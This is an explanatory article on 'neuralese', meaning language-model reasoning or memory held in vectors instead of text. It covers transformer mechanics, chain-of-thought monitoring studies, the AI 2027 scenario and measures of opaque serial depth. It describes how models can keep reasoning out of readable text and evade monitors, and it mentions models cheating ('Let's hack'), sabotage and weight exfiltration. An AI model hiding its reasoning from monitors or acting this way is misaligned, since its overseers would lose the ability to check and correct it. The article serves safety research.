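# Latent reasoning, architectural recurrence and persistent vector memory: three ideas behind the word "neuralese"

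## How a language model computes an answer, and why its written reasoning can be monitored

Latent reasoning, architectural recurrence and persistent vector memory are three ways for a language model to reason, or to keep the results of its reasoning, in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. Latent reasoning is inference that takes place in the vectors a model computes while it runs, and every current model does some of it. A model with architectural recurrence sends vectors back through layers they have already been through. A model with persistent vector memory stores vectors from one run and reads them in a later run. Writers on AI risk often call all three "neuralese". This matters for safety because AI developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the text in which their models reason, and any reasoning that moves into vectors is missing from that text.

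The case for reading a model's reasoning rests on the fact that, in ordinary language models, results from late in the network can get back to the start only as written words.

### One token through the network

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

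The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector as a communication channel, because each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its output back in, so later layers receive the sum of everything the earlier ones contributed. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, or hidden states. One run through the layers, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

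Attention needs a little more detail, because the whole argument turns on what it can reach. At each layer the model multiplies a token's current vector by three matrices that it learned in training, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of the current token $t$ with the key of every token $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

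$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Tokens after $t$ get no weight, so an earlier token's vectors never change when the text grows. The model can therefore store that token's keys and values at each layer, in what is called the KV cache, instead of computing them again. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work into a "prefill" phase, in which the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache, and a "decode" phase, in which it produces one token per step, reading the entire cache and adding one new entry per layer. The paper puts the cache at roughly 40 GiB for a model with 80 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens.

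After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's top vector by one more matrix to get a score for each entry in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities and samples a token. It then feeds that token back in as input and discards the top vector.

The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It can process a text of up to a million tokens.

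### What can depend on what

In a much smaller model with four layers, a text of three tokens gives twelve places where a layer works on a token. Token 1 is the prompt, and the model writes tokens 2 and 3. The table shows what each layer can draw on from tokens 1 and 2 when it works on token 3.

| At token 3 | Can use, from tokens 1 and 2 | Cannot use, except through a written token |
|---|---|---|
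| Layer 1 | embeddings | results of layers 1 to 4 |
| Layer 2 | embeddings, results of layer 1 | results of layers 2 to 4 |
| Layer 3 | embeddings, results of layers 1 and 2 | results of layers 3 and 4 |
| Layer 4 | embeddings, results of layers 1 to 3 | results of layer 4 |

Information moves forward along the text and up through the layers, but not down. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalize this as a rule that layer $\ell$ at position $t$ can reach the states $(t',\ell')$ with $t'<t$ and $\ell'<\ell$. Results that earlier steps computed but did not write out stay in the cache, but they are "depth-frozen", meaning that only layers above the one that produced them can use them.

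Suppose, for simplicity, that a one-token prompt asks for the birth year of the composer of *Carmen*. While processing token 1, layer 3 identifies the composer as Bizet, but the model's knowledge of his birth year is stored in layer 2. Layer 2 has already processed token 1, and on later tokens it can use nothing higher than layer 1. Layer 4 can use the name but doesn't store the date. The model therefore can't produce the answer unless it first writes "Bizet" as token 2. The name then enters at the bottom and passes through layer 2, so the model can write "1838" as token 3.

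Real models fail in this way. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions in which the model finds the intermediate answer too late for its remaining layers to compute the final one. Manually feeding the late vector back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

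The small model also shows how long a chain of reasoning can get. Without writing, each step from one result to the next goes up a layer, so no chain can be longer than four layers. A prompt of three thousand tokens would let the model do more work in parallel, but it would not lengthen the chain. With writing, a chain can go up four layers at token 1, return to the bottom as token 2, go up four more, return as token 3 and go up another four, for a total of twelve layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress this difference between parallel and serial work in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, and use it to define a measure of how much serial computation a model can do between readable steps.

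Each token also carries little information back to the model's first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, as Tirosh and colleagues note, while one of DeepSeek-V4's vectors, at 16 bits per number, takes up nearly 115,000 bits. Not all of those bits are useful information, but the gap is large enough to explain why researchers keep trying to pass more than a token from one step to the next.

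Older recurrent networks passed their hidden state from each step to the next. Vaswani and colleagues deliberately dropped this because a network that must finish one word before it starts the next is slow to train, whereas a transformer can process every position of a training text at once. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) described a drawback of this design, which is that the model does not use its own highest-level results from earlier positions, although it has computed them. The restriction helps in training, but as Wang and colleagues observe, it has no benefit when the model generates text, because the model then produces one token at a time anyway.

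### Thinking in text

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before it answers and then reads back as input. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) tried an early form, training transformers to put intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". This dramatically improved the models' performance on tasks from long addition to working out what a computer program does when it runs. Later work got similar gains just by asking a model to think step by step. Developers of today's reasoning models go further and train them to write at length before they reply, using rewards for correct final answers.

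Theoretical results support this. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on how many steps the model writes. Writing adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but if it grows in proportion to that length, the model can solve sequential problems that it otherwise couldn't. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a more precise result. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. If the same transformer writes $T$ steps first, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of $T$ gates can solve.

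These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. They don't establish how hard a question a 61-layer model can answer in a single pass, so researchers have to measure that.

### The case for reading it

In July 2025, a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere drew a safety argument from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The harms that worry them most, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers or sabotaging its work, probably require planning. Planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results for later reasoning, and for any long enough chain of steps, a transformer's only such memory is its chain of thought. People can by default understand that text because the model learned to write by predicting enormous amounts of human writing.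 So a monitor, usually another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag a plan before the model carries it out.

The claim about architecture is very well established for ordinary transformers. The claim about legibility is an observation about how developers currently train models, and it could stop being true. The claim about harms is a judgement.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why dangerous reasoning might show up in the text a model writes. The model may need to write because it can't do the task otherwise, or it may tend to write, out of a habit from training, even on tasks it could do without writing. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" before they cheated on a task, but Korbak and colleagues say nobody knows how much of this success depends on need and how much on habit. The difference matters because a model can lose a habit more easily. It might learn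 that someone reads its reasoning, or a penalty on length might teach it to skip steps. The need to write goes away only when the model gets better at reasoning without text or its architecture changes.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) offers two reasons to expect a model to be candid in its reasoning. Training does not penalise anything the model writes there, and it favours text that helps the model reach a good answer. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and tested it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading only actions and final outputs, and models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. However, monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it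 is telling users what they want to hear.

### Where the argument gives out

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail. A model has to put some of its reasoning for a hard task into text, but the incriminating part could stay in activations while the text looks harmless. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down. Some dangerous acts need little reasoning, and these become more common as people trust AI systems with high-stakes work. A model could in principle give its words private meanings. Heavier training on final answers alone might pull the text away from ordinary language, and direct training on how the reasoning looks might make the text a less faithful record. New architectures that reason in vectors might not need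 to write their reasoning down at all.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts such failures by where they occur: the text lacks the information, the text presents it in a form nobody can follow, or the text is clear and the monitor still gets it wrong. Missing information is the worst of these because a better monitor cannot recover it. The paper also reports some success in training models to be easier to monitor, but warns that their growing ability to reason without text already casts doubt on the whole approach.

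A chain of thought can leave out information even when the model needs to write one to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks the model could do without writing, where the text only rationalized the answer afterward, and that the text becomes monitorable once the model needs it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave open-weight models difficult diagnosis problems and kept the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a chain of thought. Then they compared how often the model answered correctly with and without a particular fact about the patient. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers the model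 gave with it.

By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required the chain of thought, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Their explanation fits the picture of layers and tokens above. A model may need text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass, so the step the monitor is meant to detect doesn't need to be written down. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the suspicious reasoning itself takes many forward passes in a row, and they think the near-perfect results of Emmons and colleagues are probably of that kind. This narrows the argument of Korbak and colleagues more than it refutes it, because their argument was about escape plans, which are very different from an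 unstated bias in a diagnosis. But it does mean that knowing a model had to reason in text is not enough, and one also has to know which part of its reasoning needed the text.

### What is left when an episode ends

An episode is one run of a model, from its first input until its context, the text it is working from, is discarded. With an ordinary model, only the weights and any saved text outlast an episode. The weights are numbers that training sets and that running the model does not change. The saved text might be a transcript, some code or a file of notes that the model wrote for later use. A developer can change the weights by training the model on old transcripts, but that is a separate process from running it.

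Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes a stateless interface, which means a program has to resend the entire conversation each time it continues one. An option in beta testing lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

Serving systems used to free the KV cache as soon as a request ended. Li and colleagues describe a shift towards keeping it, moving it between machines and sharing it between requests, and DeepSeek-V4 saves it to disk. Vectors from one episode may therefore still be in storage when the next begins. But DeepSeek-V4 reuses them only where a new request opens with the same tokens as an old one, and the model would have computed the same keys and values for those tokens anyway. Reusing the vectors saves computation but adds no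 information beyond the text, so an observer who has the text has everything that carried over.

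## How the AI 2027 scenario joined three ideas in one word

An ordinary language model can send a late result back to its early layers only by writing it out as text, and it carries nothing but text and its fixed weights from one episode to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about the arrival of superhuman AI, describes a fictional system that has neither limit. In March 2027, thousands of AI researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find a way to add "a higher-bandwidth thought process (neuralese recurrence and memory)" to the text in which their models reason, which leads to a new model, Agent-3. A box beside the story explains the technique, and writers on neuralese still quote it.

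### What the box describes

Kokotajlo and colleagues begin with the analogy of a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing down their thoughts to know what is going on a few minutes later. This person could slowly solve a maths problem or write some code, but the work would be much easier if they could simply remember their thoughts.

The analogy fits memory better than it fits recurrence. An ordinary transformer keeps its earlier results in the KV cache, but only layers above the one that produced a result can use it. A closer comparison would be someone who remembers every conclusion but can start a new line of thought only from what is on paper.

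The technical explanation that follows is more exact. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the familiar point that an ordinary transformer must write something down whenever its reasoning takes more serial operations than it has layers. This is roughly right, though "operation" is a loose word, since one layer performs several dependent steps. Their remedy is to pass the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, back to the early layers. The illustration comes from a 2024 paper by Hao and colleagues at Meta, whose model takes its last hidden state as its next input. The box's technical explanation therefore describes one kind of architectural recurrence, vector feedback.

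Kokotajlo and colleagues, however, call the technique "neuralese" because people would probably find the vectors hard to interpret. Researchers would have to ask the model to summarize its thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools. But every vector inside an ordinary transformer is hard to interpret in the same way, so the name would fit those vectors too, even without the loop.

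AI 2027 describes memory in a separate paragraph. Older AI agents kept their long-term notes in text, while the new system keeps a bundle of vectors. It has several kinds of memory bank. Some serve a single task with many steps and might not outlast an episode. Others serve all the agents used by a person or company, or for a type of job, so they would have to last from one episode to the next.

Later passages confirm that the memory is separate from the loop. In the scenario's April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team gives Agent-3 a problem, wipes its memory, gives it the same problem in a different framing and compares the answers. The team can do this because each copy's memory is "a detachable module". Wiping it would leave the feedback path in place. Kokotajlo and colleagues also list "neuralese recurrence and long-term memory" as two separate features that Agent-3 shares with its successor.

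AI 2027 gives very little detail about the memory, however, and all the engineering in the box concerns recurrence. It doesn't explain how large the memory is, or how a model would learn to write vectors that a different run could use months later.

This is also true of their explanation for why nobody was using the technique. As far as they knew, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had not put it into their leading models, and they guessed that the gain in performance was too small to justify the less efficient training. A model that trains on the sentence "This is an example" can predict all of its words at once, because the text already supplies the input for every position. With vector feedback, the input after "This" includes a vector that doesn't exist until the model has processed "This", so the model has to take the words one at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle.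 Vaswani and colleagues had left recurrence out of the transformer for the same reason.

The argument is weaker for the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its own output, since it has to produce that output one token at a time anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues only conjecture that the gains at this stage were limited, partly because post-training (everything after the initial training on text) was a small share of all training. They expected the tradeoff to look much better by April 2027, with better techniques and more post-training. Another version of the passage, quoted in the Alignment Forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, omits this distinction and gives the loss of parallel prediction as the only obstacle. The fuller version is the better argument, and it suggests looking for vector feedback first in models that do much of their learning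 from their own output.

None of this explains why models lack persistent vector memory, because a system could store vectors at the end of an episode and still train on each text in parallel.

### How much a vector can carry

The best-known number in the box is the comparison between a token and a vector. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 choices and seventeen bits can distinguish 131,072, so a vocabulary of 100,000 falls in between:

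$$\log_2(100{,}000)\approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

That is about the size of one number in the 16-bit format common in AI training. A residual stream contains thousands of such numbers, so Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that feeding it back could transmit "over 1,000 times more information".

The arithmetic holds for any large model. If the vector has $d$ numbers of 16 bits each and the vocabulary has $V$ entries, the ratio is $16d/\log_2 V$. With 100,000 entries, the ratio is about $0.96\,d$, which is nearly the length of the vector, and it passes 1,000 when the vector has about 1,040 numbers. The table gives the figures for GPT-2 small (an OpenAI model from 2019), a medium-sized example and DeepSeek-V4.

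| Model | Vocabulary | Most a token can carry | Raw size of the vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 15.6 bits | 768 numbers, 12,288 bits | about 790 |
| Medium-sized example | 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 4,096 numbers, 65,536 bits | about 3,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | about 128,000 | 17.0 bits | 7,168 numbers, 114,688 bits | about 6,800 |

These are ratios between two ceilings. Let $C$ be what the model has worked out and $X$ the message it passes on, whether a token or a vector. Information theory gives

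$$I(C;X)\;\le\;H(X)\;\le\;\log_2(\text{number of possible messages})$$

The left term is the information the message carries about the model's results. The middle term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the message is. The table lists only the right term.

A vector could carry far less information than its number format can hold. If a model uses a vector of 4,096 numbers to pass on a yes or a no, the vector carries one bit. A trained model produces only a tiny fraction of the vectors the format allows, and many of the entries rise and fall together. A difference between two vectors also carries information only if the next pass can detect it, and a difference in the last digit of one entry will rarely change what that pass does.

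A token can also carry much less information than its maximum. It carries the full 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 possible tokens are equally likely. If the model gives one token a probability of 50% and two others 25% each, its choice carries 1.5 bits on average. So the raw ratio is a poor guide to the real one, which nobody can work out from the model's dimensions.

Other writers have noticed the problem but haven't solved it. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* points out that the benefit depends on more than about 17 of some 10,000 bits being useful, and suggests that reinforcement learning might raise the number over time. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post from early 2025, mentions "numerous reasons" to expect the theoretical ratio to fail in practice, but withholds them to avoid helping companies build more capable models. Neither post measures the ratio in practice, though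 the second reports that Meta's version of GPT-2 small, reasoning in vectors, needed between a third and a tenth as many steps for roughly the same performance. Steps and bits are different quantities, so this doesn't refute a ratio of 790, but a three- to tenfold reduction is much smaller than that number might suggest.

An ordinary model keeps far more than 16.6 bits from each forward pass. By Li and colleagues' figure for the KV cache, it keeps about 2.7 million bits for every token, which is over twenty times the largest vector in the table. Later tokens can use all of it, at the corresponding layers. Only the route from late layers back to early ones is limited to a single token. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* repeats a common misreading of the 16.6 bits when it says that everything else a forward pass computes is lost to the next one, and that "the only information kept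 is a single token". Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't claim this.

### From messages to thoughts

The word is eight years older than the AI 2027 scenario, and it began with a different meaning. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used it for messages between AI agents. In one example, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. They can exchange vectors, and training shapes these into whatever code helps the cars get across. The cars might send their exact coordinates at every moment, or they might only announce when they enter and leave. A person looking at the numbers can't tell which. The researchers described the code as "an artificial language we might call 'neuralese'". In their slides for the paper, a grid of six numbers translates as "all clear".

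Each agent in this work also had a memory vector, which it passed to itself from one time step to the next. The messages that the researchers set out to translate were separate outputs sent to the other agent. But Andreas and colleagues cite an earlier observation that the communicating agents can be treated as a single recurrent network, which makes their messages part of its internal state. Whether a vector is a message or a model's own feedback can therefore depend on where one draws the boundary of the system.

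By early 2025, the word was being used for reasoning inside a single model. *Reflections on Neuralese* applies it to a chain of thought made of vectors and explains why the translation method from 2017 wouldn't work there. That method matches a vector to an English phrase if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Suppose a user asks a model for secure code. One vector means that the model will write it faithfully, and another means that it will deceive the user. Both arise in the same situation, so the method would translate both as the user's request. The method suits agents that are cooperating, but safety researchers need to find out whether the model is cooperating.

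Kokotajlo and colleagues then added long-term memory to the word's meaning, and other writers have used it differently. Language Hat's *On Thinkish*, a post on a blog about language, quotes an essay that classes two research projects as "Neuralese": Coconut, Meta's vector feedback method, and Huginn, which repeats a block of layers for each token. In *"Thinkish" and "Neuralese" (with an aside about Llanito)*, Friedman (2026) sent a linguistics mailing list a definition from the same essay that includes the sentence "Neuralese isn't a language at all", nearly the reverse of what the word meant in 2017. A September 2026 post, *What is neuralese?*, restricts the term to the step in which a model's output returns as input, then applies it to reports that OpenAI's Astra model reuses some of its internal layers.

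In December 2026, the Axios article *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) again used the word for communication. It reported a warning by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and presented it as a warning about agents that talk to each other in a language of their own. But the sentence it quotes from Smith is about models "increasingly doing their reasoning internally", which a model can do without communicating with other agents. On whether neuralese is already happening, Scribner lists the messages of 2017, Meta's single model that reasons in vectors, the reports about Astra, and a July 2026 experiment in which agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text. These are four different designs, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Scribner does point out that Smith didn't identify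 any agents that communicate in their own language.

The broadest definition comes from Microsoft. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) defines neuralese as AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. Taken literally, this would include an ordinary English chain of thought that a company doesn't show its users.

Baronchelli points out that even this omits something, because agents can give ordinary words new meanings. In one experiment, groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. The agents began labelling them with words like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In the last 20 rounds of a follow-up, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. Although the agents exchanged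 no vectors and anyone could read the transcript, it would still be unclear what "red" referred to.

These differences hardly matter to the plot of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that artificial languages, or English with hidden messages, might end up "functionally similar for our story", because in each case the overseers can't follow what the AIs are thinking. That is a fair reason to use one word in a story, but someone checking whether a real system does any of this needs to know what to look for, and the box in *AI 2027* combines answers to three separate questions.

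### What, by what path and for how long

Latent reasoning describes what a model computes. The four-layer model couldn't give the birth year of the composer of *Carmen* in one pass because it identified Bizet only at layer 3. If layer 1 had identified Bizet, layer 2 could have supplied the date, and the model would have written "1838" in one pass. That would have been latent reasoning, because the model would have drawn one conclusion from another without writing the first one down. Such a model has no loop and needs no vectors from an earlier episode.

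Architectural recurrence concerns the path that vectors take through a model. Suppose an engineer connects the output of layer 4 to the input of layer 1 and trains the model only to repeat the last word of its prompt. Vectors now go round the loop, but the model does no reasoning with them and discards them when the episode ends. The engineer can find the loop in the code without running the model, but has to test what the model can do to learn whether it reasons with the loop.

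Persistent vector memory concerns how long the vectors last. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy on Monday. The system saves the keys and values that each layer computed for that sentence, deletes the sentence, and loads the vectors into the same layers on Tuesday. The model can now recall the allergy although no text in its context mentions one. It has retrieved a fact without reasoning about it, and no layer's output has gone back to a lower layer. An inspector who read Tuesday's transcript and the model's code would find no hidden reasoning or loop, and would have to look in the system's storage to find the saved vectors.

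If the system in the last example instead saved Monday's vector from the top layer and fed it to layer 1 on Tuesday, the memory would also be a recurrent path from one episode to the next. Agent-3's shared memory banks might work in either way, and *AI 2027* does not specify which.

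## Measuring how much a model can compute between readable steps

Architectural recurrence and persistent vector memory can both lengthen the chain of reasoning a model completes before it has to write anything down. The increase varies greatly between designs, so researchers have looked for a common scale. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read.

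Counting layers was good enough for the four-layer model that had to write "Bizet", but it works badly for comparing real models because "layer" has no fixed meaning. One engineer might count a normalization step, which rescales a vector, as a separate layer, while another might include it in the adjacent layer. An attention layer also does more operations in sequence than a plain matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore took their unit from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires.

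### Counting gates

In complexity theory, a circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations called gates. Wires carry numbers from one gate to the next and never lead back to an earlier one. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to how long the calculation would take with unlimited processors.

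Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a gate to combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. A gate may also apply a function to a single number if the function is analytic (roughly, very smooth) or consists of analytic pieces. This covers the exponential function and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every number has the same fixed precision, because otherwise a designer could hide a lot of computation in extra digits.

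A gate takes at most two numbers, so a long sum needs several rounds. To add eight numbers, a circuit adds four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up.

Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units each. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies ReLU. In the first hidden layer there is only one input, so the path passes through one multiplication and one ReLU. In the second it passes through a multiplication, two rounds of adding and a ReLU. The output needs a multiplication and two more rounds of adding:

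$$(1+1)+(1+2+1)+(1+2)=9$$

If each hidden layer had 4,000 units instead of four, each sum would take twelve rounds instead of two, and the depth would rise from 9 to 29. The network would have about a million times as many weights between its hidden layers, but its longest chain of operations would be only about three times as long.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition uses the depth of the shallowest one. It also limits the number of gates to a polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without that limit, a lookup table with the right answer for every possible input would make any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any correct circuit within the size limit gives an upper bound on the depth. The published depths of real models are all upper bounds.

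### From one readable step to the next

To get from depth to *opaque* depth, someone has to mark the points in the computation that people can interpret. For each such point $u$, let $f^u$ be the function that computes it from the interpretable points that come before it. Opaque serial depth is the largest of the resulting depths:

$$\max_{u}\ \text{Depth}(f^u)$$

In an ordinary language model, the prompt and every written token count as interpretable, so the longest opaque path is one forward pass. The KV cache doesn't lengthen this path, because a path through the cache still goes through the layers only once.

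Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest they analysed has about a billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back at most 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text and each have a depth of $151+2\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Looking up the embedding, normalizing the final vector and scoring the possible next tokens add 48. The total is $4{,}370+8\log_2 T$, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the total is 4,490.

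The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and a bound of 11,662. It has 27 times as many parameters as the small model but only 2.6 times the depth.

These calculations take hours by hand, so the researchers also released a program that produces a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bound for the small Gemma model is 5,728, 28% higher than the hand calculation, because it misses some shortcuts. They used the program to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward parts, are probably shallower than models that use every part for every token. Their mixture-of-experts example had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters. This is thin evidence, because the example also had fewer layers, 28 compared with 48.

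### What changes when the design changes

For other designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use $O(\cdot)$ notation, which describes how depth grows but leaves out constant factors. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of a vector, $T$ is the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of vectors that the model feeds back in place of written reasoning.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Where the length comes from |
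|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $O(L(\log T+\log D))$ | one climb through the layers |
| Recurrent blocks | $O((L+T)\log D)$ | one climb, plus a step for each token |
| Continuous chain of thought | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D))$ | a full climb for each vector |
| Persistent opaque memory | no bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | further climbs in every episode |

The two logarithms in the first row come from sums. Attention adds up contributions from as many as $T$ tokens, and a matrix multiplication adds up $D$ products.

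A recurrent block replaces attention with a running vector that the model updates at every token. An opaque path can then move along the text one update at a time, as well as up through the layers. It can't return to a lower layer, so depth grows with the sum of the number of layers, $L$, and the number of tokens, $T$, rather than their product. For a long text, $T$ is far larger than $L$ and accounts for nearly all the depth.

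Vector feedback also returns the result of each pass to the first layer, where it can go through all the layers again, so the depth is the number of layers times the number of vectors. This formula assumes that nobody can read the vectors. If a tool could reliably turn each one into words, the vectors would count as interpretable and the depth would fall back to that of a single pass. The measured depth of the same architecture could therefore change as interpretability research improves.

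Storing memory as text does not change the depth, because the path of computation ends where the model writes the note. If the model can instead read a stored vector, process it further and store the result, the chain of computation behind that vector can grow for as long as the system runs.

### A hundred vectors and a hundred episodes

In the small Gemma model, the layers and the final normalization take 4,459 of the 4,490 steps. Looking up the embedding takes 19, and scoring the next token takes 12.

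Suppose engineers convert the model so that it feeds back 100 vectors before it answers. A vector that returns as input skips both the lookup and the scoring. The model runs once to produce each vector and once more to turn the last of them into a token, which makes 101 runs:

$$19+101\times 4{,}459+12=450{,}390$$

If the model wrote 100 tokens of reasoning instead, the total computation would be about the same, but the opaque depth would still be 4,490.

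Now suppose the engineers replace the loop with a memory. The model reasons in ordinary text, but it saves its top vector at the end of each episode and reads that vector into its first layer in the next. However much it writes in between, the path from the old vector to the new one goes through the layers once. By the end of the 101st episode, the depth has again reached 450,390. The loop might reach that depth in a few seconds, while a model that runs one episode a day would take more than three months. After 10,000 episodes, the depth would be about 45 million. If the model also fed back 100 vectors within each episode, it would be about 4.5 billion.

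Some vector memories don't accumulate depth this way. If a system loads saved keys and values back into the layers they came from, as in the nut allergy example, no path can be longer than one climb through the layers, so the depth would stay close to 4,490 even after a thousand episodes. A low depth therefore doesn't rule out persistent vector memory.

### Which outputs count as readable

Everything so far depends on which steps count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given step, which requires a finished model, or asking what training shaped that step to do.

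In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) turned the idea about training into a rule that a developer can apply before training starts. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, a safety organization that wants companies to disclose such figures and let outsiders verify them.

Under their rule, an output is "natural-language-rooted" only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose. Nearly every possible output must get its meaning from that training, except for a few markers to which people gave a meaning, such as the one that ends a text. Developers also must not convert the model to use the outputs as some other kind of data. If they trained it to encode its activations in English words, for instance, those words would not count as readable.

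Sheffield and colleagues add a warning sign that follows from these conditions: if training works backwards through an output, the output doesn't count as readable. Training adjusts a network by working backwards from its errors to the weights that caused them. Sampling a token breaks this chain, so training can't make small adjustments to the token to make it more useful to the next pass.

Vectors fed back from the last layer don't count as interpretable, and neither do invented tokens that a model learns to use without any connection to human language. The two groups disagree about blended tokens, where a model passes on a weighted mixture of several words instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these as interpretable because they come from ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed, but Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never met such mixtures in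 its original training. For a model that uses 100 blended tokens, whether they count as interpretable changes the depth by a factor of about 100.

Ordinary post-training never changes the count, because the layers and the set of possible outputs stay the same. This is true whether a developer uses prompts, trains the model on another model's output, rewards correct answers, penalizes long reasoning, or rewards how the reasoning looks. It remains true even if the text turns into gibberish.

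Sheffield and colleagues deliberately left legibility out of the measure, because nobody can know before training how garbled a model's reasoning will become. They also worry that a legibility requirement would encourage developers to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which might make it less honest. As a result, a model that reasons in a private code can have exactly the same depth as one that reasons in plain English. Depth also stays the same when a developer trains a model to do several formerly written steps within a single pass, even though more of the reasoning is then hidden.

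Even clear text may show only part of what the model computed. A text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage at once, might change "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" without writing down why.

### Depth in current models

When Sheffield and colleagues applied their measure to open-weight models, they found that it closely followed the number of layers. None of the models that reason in text had a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

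$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

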